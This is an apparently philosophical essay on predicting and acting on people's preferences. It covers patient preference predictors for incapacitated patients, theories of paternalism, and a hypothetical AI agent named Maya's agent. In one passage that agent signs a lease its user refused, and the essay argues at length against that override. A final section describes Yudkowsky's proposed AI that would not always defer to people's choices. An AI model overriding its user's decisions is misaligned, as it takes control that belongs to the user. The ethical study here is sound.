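Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help surrogates. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and look for correlations with facts such as age and sex. The predictor would use the same facts about Ruth to estimate what she would most likely want. Her daughter and the doctors would consider the estimate along with everything else they knew.

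Earp and several co-authors proposed a personalised version in 2024, called the P4. It would be a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on texts from Ruth's own life, which might include emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and recorded interviews. Her doctors could then describe her condition and ask which treatment she would want, and the model would generate a written answer, perhaps with reasons. Ideally she would have agreed beforehand to this use of her data. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to inform surrogates, not replace them, but they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025), no hospital had adopted any such predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal.

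### What the tests measured

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working prototype, using conventional machine learning. They used data from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation after a cardiac or respiratory arrest. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information likely to be in hospital records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each model on people it had not been trained on. Mean accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

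This is less impressive than it sounds if most people give the same answer. Using the Swiss survey, *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* found that 58.6% wanted resuscitation, and *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* found that 65.2% did. If the prototype's sample was similar, guessing "yes" for everybody would have come within about five to twelve percentage points of the best model.

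The participants were also answering a question about an imagined emergency. In the study of survival rates, only 9.3% correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital, and people who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model can predict such answers accurately without predicting what people would want if they knew the odds. Starke and colleagues showed that their method can predict a survey answer about as well as a person's partner can. They did not test it on patients who had lost capacity, or study whether it would help doctors and families make better decisions.

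The higher figure of about 85%, which Earp and colleagues cite in favour of the P4, comes from a very different experiment. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Park and colleagues used interviews of about two hours with 1,052 people to create a simulation of each person. They gave both the participants and the simulations questions from the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire on subjects ranging from government spending to the existence of God. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers gave the participants the survey again two weeks later. The simulations' answers matched the participants' original answers about 85% as well as the participants' second answers did.

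The simulations' score of 85% cannot be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, although Earp and colleagues remark that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. The 68% is the share of answers that surrogates got right, while the 85% is relative to how often participants repeated their own answers. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched only 68% of the participants' answers. We could infer little about Ruth even from a fair comparison, because someone's views on government spending may be much easier or harder to predict than her views on ventilation. Marchegiani (2026) adds, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, that Park and colleagues gave the model each interview transcript to read as it answered, whereas the P4 would be fine-tuned on years of miscellaneous writing, which she expects to work less well.

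### Whether the prediction rests on the patient's own reasons

Ruth's doctors might use the original predictor to estimate that most women of her age and background would refuse the ventilator. Critics object that this is evidence about other women. Even if Ruth would have refused too, the prediction was not based on anything she valued, so it is hard to see how following it respects her.

One reply is that Ruth might have wanted her doctors to use whatever method was most likely to get her the treatment she preferred. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that earlier research found strong support for predictors among patients, which suggests that many people feel this way. Earp and colleagues reply differently: they would base the prediction on what Ruth herself wrote and said.

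Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss prototype, thought that personal data would not be enough, because respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences and applying it to her situation. They argued that a friend who knows Ruth's life story can do this, but a language model only continues patterns in text. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows why. They also doubt that relatives often understand a patient's reasoning, given how frequently relatives get her preferences wrong.

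They also point out that a language model can provide reasons for people to assess. In their example, the model's output cites an email in which John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. If the email exists, it is good evidence, and John's family can consider when and why he wrote it. But the model may have reached its prediction in some other way and found the email afterwards, so the family should treat the email as evidence about John and not as an explanation of how the model reached its prediction.

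### Annoni's challenge

In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), the Italian bioethicist Marco Annoni argues against an assumption that both sides of this dispute share, that substituted judgment gets its moral force from respect for autonomy. Autonomy involves making one's own decisions, and an unconscious patient makes none. Giving her the treatment she would have picked therefore does not respect her autonomy, though it may be good for other reasons, such as honouring the particular person she was.

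Earp and colleagues defend the usual view that substituted judgment respects the autonomy a patient used to have. They add that what the patient wanted while she had capacity generally carries some weight even with people who value individual autonomy less than Western bioethicists do.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "autonomy". If we follow Enoch in distinguishing sovereignty from non-alienation, Annoni is right about the first and Earp and colleagues are right about the second. This justifies asking what Ruth would have wanted, but it doesn't give a good prediction the authority of her own decision. An advance directive therefore differs in kind from even the best substituted judgment, and doctors should not treat a prediction as a directive.

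### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani thinks the P4 fails on its own terms. Its supporters want a prediction that is accurate and that rests on evidence about this particular patient. She argues that they cannot have both in any useful way:

1. Ruth's emails and other records either contain evidence of her values that bears on the decision, or they do not.
2. If they do, her daughter and the doctors should look at that evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
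3. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns it learned from other people's writing, so the P4 is unhelpful.

For the second step, Marchegiani argues that fine-tuning loses information. Ruth may have written "just switch me off" as a joke to her sister, or in earnest after her husband's death. Anyone who finds the message can see its date and recipient, but the fine-tuned model has learned only from its words.

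For the third step, she imagines a model that has picked up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It might correctly predict that a patient who does the first two would refuse, but critics disliked this same kind of evidence in the original predictor. The model's prediction is also more misleading than the original predictor's, because it may be written in Ruth's style, and her daughter could not tell a well-founded prediction from a plausible guess.

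Starke and Jox had a similar worry about models falling back on what they learned from other people. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects a model, and they want to settle it by building and testing the system. Some tests of related systems support the critics. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined whether models could predict individuals' answers to personality questionnaires. The models' average error was often low, but mainly because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4, by now an old model, was the clearest exception, and only for some traits. GPT-4 also correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments in Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* However, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn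 Patient Preferences?* that such results came from data in which patients had similar preferences, so they do not show that a model can tell one patient from another.

Evidence about a person can be relevant without stating her preference, which weakens the dilemma. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers collected people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Language models barely improved at predicting a person's decisions when they saw 20 of them, but a simple neural network trained on the same 20 predicted her other decisions with 82% accuracy when she had to pick one of the patients. No single decision revealed what she would do next, but together they formed a pattern that a person reading the list could easily have missed. In such a case, a predictor is both needed and helpful.

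Marchegiani could reply that few people leave behind 20 clear decisions about kidneys or ventilators, and that someone willing to answer 20 questions about her own treatment could write a directive instead. This is a reasonable objection to relying on old emails, but it is weaker against a questionnaire designed for the purpose. A directive covers only the situations its author thought of, while a pattern in her answers may also apply to situations she didn't think of.

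Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Ruth's records and show her daughter the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. This avoids attributing to Ruth views she did not express. But her daughter would still have to weigh the passages and predict what Ruth would want, and relatives do not predict this very well. She would also depend on the software to find the right passages.

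### The family's part

Suppose the screen shows a 78% chance that Ruth would refuse the ventilator, but her daughter believes she would accept it. Critics fear that the daughter will find it hard to argue with a number, or that the doctors will expect her to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. A conflicting prediction might also help the daughter notice that she is thinking of her own grief more than her mother's wishes. Ruth's family could decline to see the prediction unless she was known to want it used, in which case using it would be the default. People would remain responsible for the decision either way.

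An anonymous reviewer of their article doubted that the tool would stay optional in practice, because surrogates might feel obliged to use it and staff might be distressed when families went against it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and recommend small trials to measure such pressure. But they may understate how hard it is to make the prediction useful while keeping it just one more source of information. It will correct few of the daughter's mistakes if she can ignore it whenever she dislikes it, and it becomes more than information if ignoring it counts against her.

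*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Many thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. This reverses the usual order of standards, in which the surrogate's role is to apply the patient's preferences. Still, a daughter may have a claim to be involved in decisions about her dying mother's care that does not depend on how well she predicts her mother's preferences.

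A predictor of patients' preferences could also make the surrogate's task easier. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* describes a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt about their decisions. Knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences was what most often helped them.

Patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them have the most to gain from a predictor, because their doctors may otherwise know nothing about what they wanted. They are also most at risk from its mistakes, since nobody who knows them is there to correct it. Earp and colleagues think hospitals would need special safeguards for these patients.

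### Approving the predictions in advance

Two commentaries on the P4 suggest using it much earlier. Ballantyne and Style propose that it fill in a draft advance directive while the person still has capacity, so she can approve or edit its predictions. Milian and Bhattacharyya describe a similar "living will" written with the P4's help. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea.

Suppose Ruth did this five years before her stroke. The P4 predicted that she would refuse a ventilator if she was unlikely to speak again, and she read the prediction, thought about it and signed it. The system might have produced the same sentence on the day of the stroke, but by signing it Ruth refused the ventilator herself. The doctors should follow it for that reason, and they no longer need to ask how accurate the system is. If she had crossed it out and asked for a two-week trial on the ventilator, they should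 follow that instead, even if everyone who knew her found it out of character.

Ruth's approval has to be real, since it gives the document its authority. She could easily approve a 40-page draft without reading it, as Maya did with her lease, and even if she read it all, the wording might sway her. She would also need to know the facts, including how often people in her condition recover. It might help to ask her the most important questions before showing her the prediction.

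Ruth might instead approve the predictor itself by writing that her doctors should rely on it for anything she has not covered. This would resemble Maya's mandate. Ruth would have decided how others should choose for her, although she had never considered a ventilator. Her doctors would then have a much better reason to rely on the prediction than its accuracy alone.

Advance approval does not remove the usual weaknesses of directives. Ferrario and colleagues think developers are wrong to treat predictors as sophisticated copies of directives, which apply a few general preferences regardless of setting. The prognosis can change quickly in the first days after a severe brain injury, and a sentence that Ruth approved years ago may not fit what her doctors learn on the third day.

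### What better accuracy would change

If a predictor matched patients' wishes 95% of the time and relatives did so 68% of the time, doctors would have a strong reason to consult it. Ruth's daughter would need good grounds for rejecting its prediction, such as a recent conversation that the system had no record of. If a patient had no surrogate, doctors would find it hard to justify ignoring the prediction.

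Such a figure would be hard to establish, however. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never regains capacity, and that illness may have changed a patient who does. Researchers therefore have to test predictors mostly on the answers that people with capacity give about imaginary situations, or on people who are about to lose capacity.

Developers also have to decide what the system should predict. In a post on a BMJ blog, the developers of a planned resuscitation tool say they are unsure whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's records, the one she would have wanted, the one she and her doctor would have agreed on, or whether doctors would in fact attempt resuscitation. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something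 else. They would therefore set aside a refusal like that of Enoch's anxious patient. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a system that did what Earp and colleagues want would be marked wrong whenever a person's stated choice did not fit their deeper values.

Accurate predictions also would not settle how much a patient's earlier preferences should count. A man with advanced dementia may have said at 60 that he would refuse antibiotics in that condition, yet at 80 seem to enjoy his meals and his garden. If he developed a life-threatening infection, his doctors would still have to decide whether to follow his earlier preference and let him die, even if they could predict that preference perfectly.

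If Ruth wakes up and can follow the conversation, her doctors have to ask her about the ventilator, even though the predictor might be more accurate, since patients are often poor judges of what they will later want. If she says no, the doctors should not use the ventilator.

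## Acting for capable adults who have not chosen

Once Ruth can answer for herself, her doctors can no longer justify deciding for her because somebody has to. Maya's agent never had that justification, because Maya had capacity all along. She had not yet decided about the flat or, in the override version, had decided against it. If the agent accepts the flat for her own good, that is paternalism, which means interfering with or replacing a person's choice for her benefit.

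The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a fuller definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will promote her welfare, interests or values. The override meets all three conditions. The prediction version is less clear because the agent is trying to do what Maya would do, not what it thinks she ought to do.

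### Mill's bridge

In the most famous example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Enoch's case of the man at the unstable bridge is much the same, except that a language barrier prevents the warning. Mill thought that anyone could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if crossing was merely risky, he thought others could only warn the man, because nobody else could judge whether his reason for crossing was worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

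Suppose Maya is about to pay a deposit to a fraudster who has copied her landlord's emails. If her agent has established that the account is not the landlord's, it can hold the payment while it tells her, because she does not want to pay a fraudster. If it only thinks the deposit is too high, it should say so and let her pay.

A soft paternalist would stop a man from crossing a dangerous bridge only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows about the danger. If both are true, the soft paternalist would let him cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Gerald Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose the wrong means to their ends, from strong paternalists, who also interfere when they think the ends themselves are mistaken. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who tries to jump from a window because he expects to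 float down, but not one who tries to jump because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

Mill's case against hard paternalism rests partly on people's knowledge of their own good. He thought they were usually its best guardians, and he treated a voluntary choice as evidence that the chooser finds the thing desirable, or at least bearable. An AI system that never erred about a person's good would remove this part of his case. It could even determine whether the man's reason for crossing the unsafe bridge was worth the risk. But Mill also valued choosing because it develops a person's character, and someone whom others always steer to the right choice gets no practice in choosing.

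### Whose life it is

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism, at least as a reason for criminal laws. His reason, quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, was that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else". Enoch calls this idea sovereignty. It does not depend on how well the person judges, so it would apply just as much if an AI system judged better.

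Feinberg protected an adult's choice only if it was voluntary enough. Pressure, factual mistakes, strong emotion, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A quick decision to turn down a flat would therefore be voluntary enough, while an equally quick decision to stop taking heart medicine might not be.

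Arneson thinks this gives sovereignty too much weight, because any right can matter very little on a particular occasion. A man who has fallen from a tall building has a right not to be shot on the way down, but the bullet would shorten his life by only a few seconds. Likewise, a seat-belt law and a theocracy both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law hardly affects their control over their lives. If the benefit is enormous and the interference slight, he thinks insisting on the right is "fanaticism".

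He also doubts Feinberg's claim that a nonvoluntary choice is nobody's. Some people are impulsive by nature and would dislike being otherwise. An agent that delayed all of Maya's impulse purchases by a day to protect the "real" Maya might frustrate a woman who enjoys buying on impulse.

Arneson's argument about seat belts seems right, but it does not give anyone general permission to improve other people's decisions. It applies only when a very small interference can do a great deal of good, and signing a lease for someone is not a small interference.

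### Replacing her judgement

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for someone else's in a matter that is properly hers. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) develops this view. On Cholbi's account, a paternalist intervenes in the working of another person's will because he thinks her judgement on the matter is worse than his own, which makes the intervention both an intrusion and an insult.

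This explains how someone can act paternalistically without coercing anyone. Suppose the agent hides a listing because it expects Maya to fall for the high ceilings and ignore the traffic. She deliberates as she would have otherwise, but about a list the agent has edited for her own good. Cholbi counts such omissions as paternalistic. He also explains why consent matters. If Maya has asked the agent not to show her flats on main roads, it is using her judgement when it hides one.

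An agent can insult capable adults by choosing for them, even if it is the better judge. A grandmaster watching two friends play chess may see a winning move that neither has noticed, but he still should not reach over and play it. His greater skill gives them a reason to ask him for advice. Cholbi agrees that respect requires some deference even to people who reason badly.

He does not think this settles every case, because a paternalist can do enough good to outweigh the wrong. The size of the wrong depends on which of three powers the paternalist interferes with. These are, roughly, the powers to recognise what is worth pursuing, to choose among such things, and to work out how to achieve them. An agent that corrects Maya's route to work interferes only with the last, while one that decides she ought to want a quieter life interferes with something much closer to who she is.

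### Saving people from their mistakes

Sarah Conly (2013) defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. She starts with someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he ignored a warning, nearly everyone would pull the glass away. Conly thinks many ordinary decisions are similar, because psychologists have shown that people often reason too badly to reach their own goals. She would have governments ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portion sizes and make people save more. She argues that education has not worked well enough, since about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and most smokers probably wished they did not.

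Conly also doubts that soft paternalism is a stable position. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets know the accident figures but have never vividly imagined living with a brain injury. They are informed if that requires only knowing the figures, but if it also requires appreciating what the figures mean, soft paternalists can justify almost as much interference as hard ones. She concludes that we should simply ask whether each intervention does more good than harm, counting the psychological and social costs of coercion.

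We can tell clear cases apart even though, as Conly rightly says, people can be more or less informed and no sharp line divides the two. Someone who has read an offer and refused it is usually far better informed than the man with the antifreeze. Conly also proposes laws passed by an elected government, and she does not want individuals interfering in each other's lives. She reassures readers that no group would gain a claim to rule another, because everybody shares the same weaknesses. That reason would not apply to an AI system that lacked those weaknesses, and whoever controlled the system would have an argument for ruling others, which Conly says no human group has.

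The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommend a milder approach, the "nudge", which changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding anything or significantly changing financial incentives. Their best-known example is the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. More employees save when their employer enrols them in a pension automatically and lets them leave than when they have to fill in a form to join. Some employees therefore have pensions they never chose. Thaler and Sunstein reply that there has to be some default, and that "no pension unless you ask" is also a default.

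Critics object that people often do not know they are being nudged. This is easily fixed by telling them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew about it. A harder objection to answer is that defaults exploit inertia. The employee saves for retirement only because she has not got round to stopping, and the good result encourages her to leave the next form unread too. Critics also call nudges manipulative, though people may apply this word mostly to aims they dislike. In a 2015 study by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left and the right approved of nudges when the examples matched their own politics and objected when the examples matched the other side's.

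Pension defaults are defensible largely because an employee who notices the deduction can stop it. An agent that accepts a flat for Maya unless she objects is much harder to defend if she is flying over the Atlantic and cannot object before midnight. Its makers also cannot argue, as employers can, that some default was inevitable. If nobody does anything, Maya has no lease, which is normal for someone who has not agreed to one.

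### Raz on authority

So far the AI system has only been a possible meddler. But if it really does decide better than Maya, perhaps she ought to do as it tells her. Joseph Raz, whose definition of normative powers appeared earlier, held that authorities are legitimate when they perform a service for the people subject to them. His account requires at least two things:

1. The normal justification thesis, in the version given in *The Service Conception*, requires that a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority's directives guide her than if she did not.
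2. The matter must be one where it is more important to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself. Philosophers often call this the independence condition.

The directives must also be based on the person's own reasons, not on what suits the authority. Directives that pass these tests replace her own weighing of the question. If a satnav is good, a driver who follows its directions will do better than one who combines them with her own hunch at every junction.

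The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody can accept authority and remain morally autonomous. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Raz's account against this argument. Raz could reply that a person can use her own judgement to decide whose judgement to follow, as the driver does when she buys the satnav.

Raz also thought that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes this to mean that they must be able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises the condition. The condition matters for AI because a system might be better than its users at something they cannot check.

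### A pension and a partner

Suppose Maya is 32 and has to divide her pension savings among several funds, and an AI system does this better than she does. Much of its advantage might come from noticing fees. Saving £3,000 a year for 35 years in funds that grow by 5% a year before fees would leave her with about £260,000 if the fee is 0.2%, and about £212,000 if it is 1.2%. She has good reason to want the larger sum whether or not she enjoys choosing funds, so the first condition is easily met.

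The second is probably met too. Few people think their lives are less their own because they did not pick their bond fund, and many would pay to avoid having to. Maya can also partly check the system by looking at its fees and at how thousands of earlier customers did. But the system has to start from her aims. If she wants to retire at 55 or refuses to profit from tobacco, it must choose funds accordingly, and it should not decide those matters for her. Even if it is good at choosing bonds, it may not be good at judging how much of her pay she should save for old age.

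Suppose she is deciding between Daniel and Tom, and the system correctly predicts that she would be happier with Tom. The first condition may already fail, because many of a person's reasons for staying with a partner come from having chosen him and built a life with him. The system cannot weigh those reasons as if they existed before the choice. But suppose it takes this into account and Tom is still the better choice.

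The second condition is not met, because choosing a partner is one of the clearest cases in which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Maya could reasonably listen to the system, as people listen to their friends, but she would have no duty to obey it. She could not easily check its judgment either, because she cannot live with both men for 30 years and compare. Tom would also have to choose her, and the system cannot make that choice for him, however well it understands Maya.

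Raz's second condition doesn't specify which matters people should decide for themselves. Some people sincerely prefer to have their parents arrange their marriage. The most plausible answer is that a person may hand over even a decision like this, but nobody may take it from her on the ground that she would be better off.

Even the pension case does not give the system permission to move Maya's money. Raz's account is about when she should follow a directive, and in the prediction and override versions the system has not given her one. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz to AI in government and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A system that is never wrong about pensions is certainly a theoretical authority. Raz's conditions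 are supposed to show when it is also a practical one, but acting in someone's place requires a further justification.

Other philosophers think that legitimacy depends on who decides as well as how well they decide. Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), argues that the right people must hold power, as well as use it for the right purposes and in the right way. He thinks that some decisions belonged to the public health authorities of liberal democracies, whether or not others weighed the relevant values correctly. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of when democratic authority is legitimate. Lazar has also argued, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), that those who exercise power owe the political community an explanation of their decisions. These arguments are about governing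 a whole society, and Maya's home is not a matter for collective decision. But the point about the right people still applies, because Maya is the right person to decide about her home.

### What choosing is worth

People do not always want to choose. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why they sometimes do by distinguishing three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it.

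Choosing has instrumental value when it helps people get what they want. Scanlon likes to order his own food because his choices usually predict what he will enjoy. In an exotic restaurant, however, he might eat better if a more knowledgeable friend ordered for him. If an AI system never errs, choosing for oneself loses its instrumental value and may even become a nuisance.

Scanlon illustrates the second kind with an anniversary present. He wants to choose the present for his wife himself, although she would be more certain to like it if she chose it. The present means something because it reflects his feelings, his memory of what she likes and the trouble he took. He first called this kind of value "demonstrative" and later "representative". He wants to choose his own furniture and career for a similar reason.

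If a perfect predictor ordered exactly the anniversary present Scanlon would have chosen for his wife and had it delivered in his name, it would suit her as well as one he had bought himself, and it would even reflect his taste. But it would not show that he had remembered the anniversary, because he might have forgotten it. So even if a perfect predictor could choose the same thing, choosing for himself would keep most of its representative value, which is the value of what a choice shows about the person making it. That value is sometimes negative. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer someone else to decide, so that the result does not express his view of either.

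Choosing has symbolic value because it reflects a person's standing. When adults normally make a certain decision for themselves, taking it away from one of them implies that she is not competent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat a worse one, to avoid revealing his ignorance of French food. This value depends on custom, so an infallible AI system might gradually reduce it, just as people don't generally feel belittled by using a calculator. If everyone's agent chose their flats, Maya would not be singled out when hers did, but she would be if the agent overrode her refusal while respecting other users' refusals.

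People disagree about how much a given choice is worth. Scanlon regards the freedom to go without a seat belt as trivial, but others do not. He therefore thinks that moral arguments about rules have to use rough, standard values. By these standards, it is very important to choose what one wears and whom one lives with, and much less important to choose these things for others. This helps with the gap in Raz's account, because an agent's developers can assume that most customers care more about choosing a partner than a bond fund, as long as customers who feel differently can say so.

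### The result machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. In the passage from 1974 reprinted as *The Experience Machine*, he argued that most people would refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were. He then imagined machines that would supply what the first one left out. A transformation machine would make its users into the sort of people they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves.

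The prediction version of Maya's story is much like a result machine that runs for one evening. Nobody deceives her, and the flat is real. Nozick thought that the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". His objection applies even though the result machine, by definition, makes no mistakes. A keen gardener who owned one would get the garden she would have planted each spring, without doing any of the planting herself.

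However, most people use small result machines. A standing order pays the rent they would have paid anyway, and they don't miss writing the cheque. Nozick allowed that limited use of the experience machine might be harmless, and the same seems true here. The gardener's case is worse because she wants to do the gardening herself, whereas most tenants only want their rent paid. Looking for a flat falls between the two, since some people want to do it themselves and others only want the flat. Unlike a tenant who sets up a standing order, Maya in the prediction version has not decided to use anything.

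### Being glad afterwards

A company whose agent has acted for someone without asking can often point to a grateful customer. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that she will later see the wisdom of it. This is a reasonable way to think about children, who can't yet judge such matters but eventually will, but Maya is already able to judge them.

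Arneson gives the example of young adults who choose to smoke because they like the image, knowing that older people usually regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their future regret does not make their present choice less voluntary, and a ban would be just as paternalistic even if they later approved of it. People also have to repay debts that their older selves think were unwise. Arneson thinks hard paternalism can be justified, but the justification would have to be the good it does, not the later approval.

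Gratitude is also less informative when the intervention produced it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined two people with different religious beliefs and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their will. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards. Rawls thought this could not justify converting either of them. Since people would approve of the conversion whichever way it went, their approval cannot show which belief is better. Similarly, Beth would be grateful to the dean who had her brainwashed into loving philosophy, but the brainwashing would have produced her gratitude.

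Living in a flat also changes people's attachments, though it is not brainwashing. After six months Maya may love the morning light and have made friends with the woman downstairs. If the agent had respected her refusal and she had found somewhere else, she would probably have grown fond of that flat instead. If so, her gladness shows that she settles in well. There would be better evidence for the agent's choice if, soon after moving in, she had learned that she had misunderstood the offer and wished she had accepted it.

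Maya might also be glad of the flat without approving of what the agent did. A woman who met her husband because an airline lost her luggage is glad she met him, but she need not approve of the airline losing it. If Maya does approve of the override, she can forgive the company and tell the agent to overrule her in similar cases in future. But her later approval, like ratifying a lease, does not change what the agent was entitled to do when it signed.

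### The flat she refused

In the override version, Maya had seen the offer and refused it. A soft paternalist could defend the agent only if there was some doubt that she had understood the offer, for example if she had misread the monthly rent as £1,500 when it was £1,050. Even then, he would want the agent to check with her and perhaps ask the landlord for more time. Signing the lease closes off options for her, whereas stopping the man at the bridge keeps his open. Signing would be more like stopping him if the landlord let tenants cancel free of charge within a week, but the agent would still need a reason to doubt her refusal.

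A hard paternalist has to show that the interference is worth it. Scanlon suggests that paternalistic laws tend to seem justified when people who make the choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss, the circumstances make their choices a poor protection against it, they lose little representative value if they cannot choose, and the mistake is so common that the law does not treat any group as inferior. The override does badly on these conditions. Missing the flat would only mean that Maya has to go on looking, which is tedious. A home is one of the things people most want to reflect their own taste, and the agent has singled out her judgement as faulty. Conly's test also gives the override little support, since any benefit has to outweigh the drawback of living with an agent that may ignore what its user tells it.

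The last problem would remain even if the agent were always right, because tenants who knew it might ignore a refusal would have to take precautions against their own software, perhaps by hiding offers from it. The agent could have used its superior judgement with much less harm by telling Maya, before she boarded, why it thought she was making a mistake.

### A gas leak at night

Suppose instead that Maya has moved into a flat she chose. She hates the cold and has told the agent never to turn off the heating at night. One night, while she is asleep, a sensor detects a dangerous level of carbon monoxide from the boiler. The agent turns the boiler off, sounds an alarm and calls the fire brigade.

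The agent has gone against the words of Maya's instruction, but the case is very close to Mill's bridge. There is no time to discuss it, and Maya does not want to be poisoned. She was thinking about cold feet when she gave the instruction. She also keeps almost all her control over the heating, because she can turn the boiler back on, and if the sensor was faulty, she has lost only some sleep and warmth. The agent therefore does not need to be certain, though it would need to be before doing something drastic, such as selling her flat.

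The alarm wakes her, and she mumbles that the agent should put the heating back on. If the only risk were to her own health, Mill would normally have the agent warn her and then obey. But carbon monoxide causes confusion, and the harm could be fatal, so on Feinberg's sliding scale a mumbled order is not voluntary enough. The gas may also reach the neighbours, and she cannot consent to that risk for them. The agent should leave the boiler off until she is outside and can think clearly. If the engineer then finds that only the boiler is dangerous, Maya may decide to spend the rest of the winter at home with an electric heater, even if the agent is sure that she would be happier at her sister's.

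## Acting for all of humanity on what it would want

If Maya insists on staying at home with her electric heater, the agent has to let her stay, however sure it is that she would be happier at her sister's. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described an AI that would act for everyone alive and would not always defer to people's choices in this way. He proposed that if people could give any goal to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, they should make it do what humankind would want if people knew more and thought better.

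### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and he uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is nearly the reverse of the traditional usage, in which a volition is an act of will. In that sense, Fred's volition is to ask for box A, since that is the only choice he has made.

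Someone could help Fred by telling him to ask for box B, letting him look inside, or secretly moving the diamond into box A. A soft paternalist would prefer the first two, because they let Fred choose once he knows the facts. But a quick explanation would not settle some of the questions that a superintelligence might face. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and he would need years of education before he could say what kind of AI he wanted. Yet even without knowing what a paperclip is, he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

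Yudkowsky's AI would build a model of each person's mind and work out what that person would want after certain changes. He describes four:

- Knowing more: Fred learns where the diamond is.
- Thinking faster, or better: someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought he would find a simpler way and prefer it.
- Being more the people we wish we were: Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates him, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If his hatred faded, his decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's extrapolated volition.
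- Having "grown up farther together": people change through contact with one another, so the AI would also have to model how they would influence each other.

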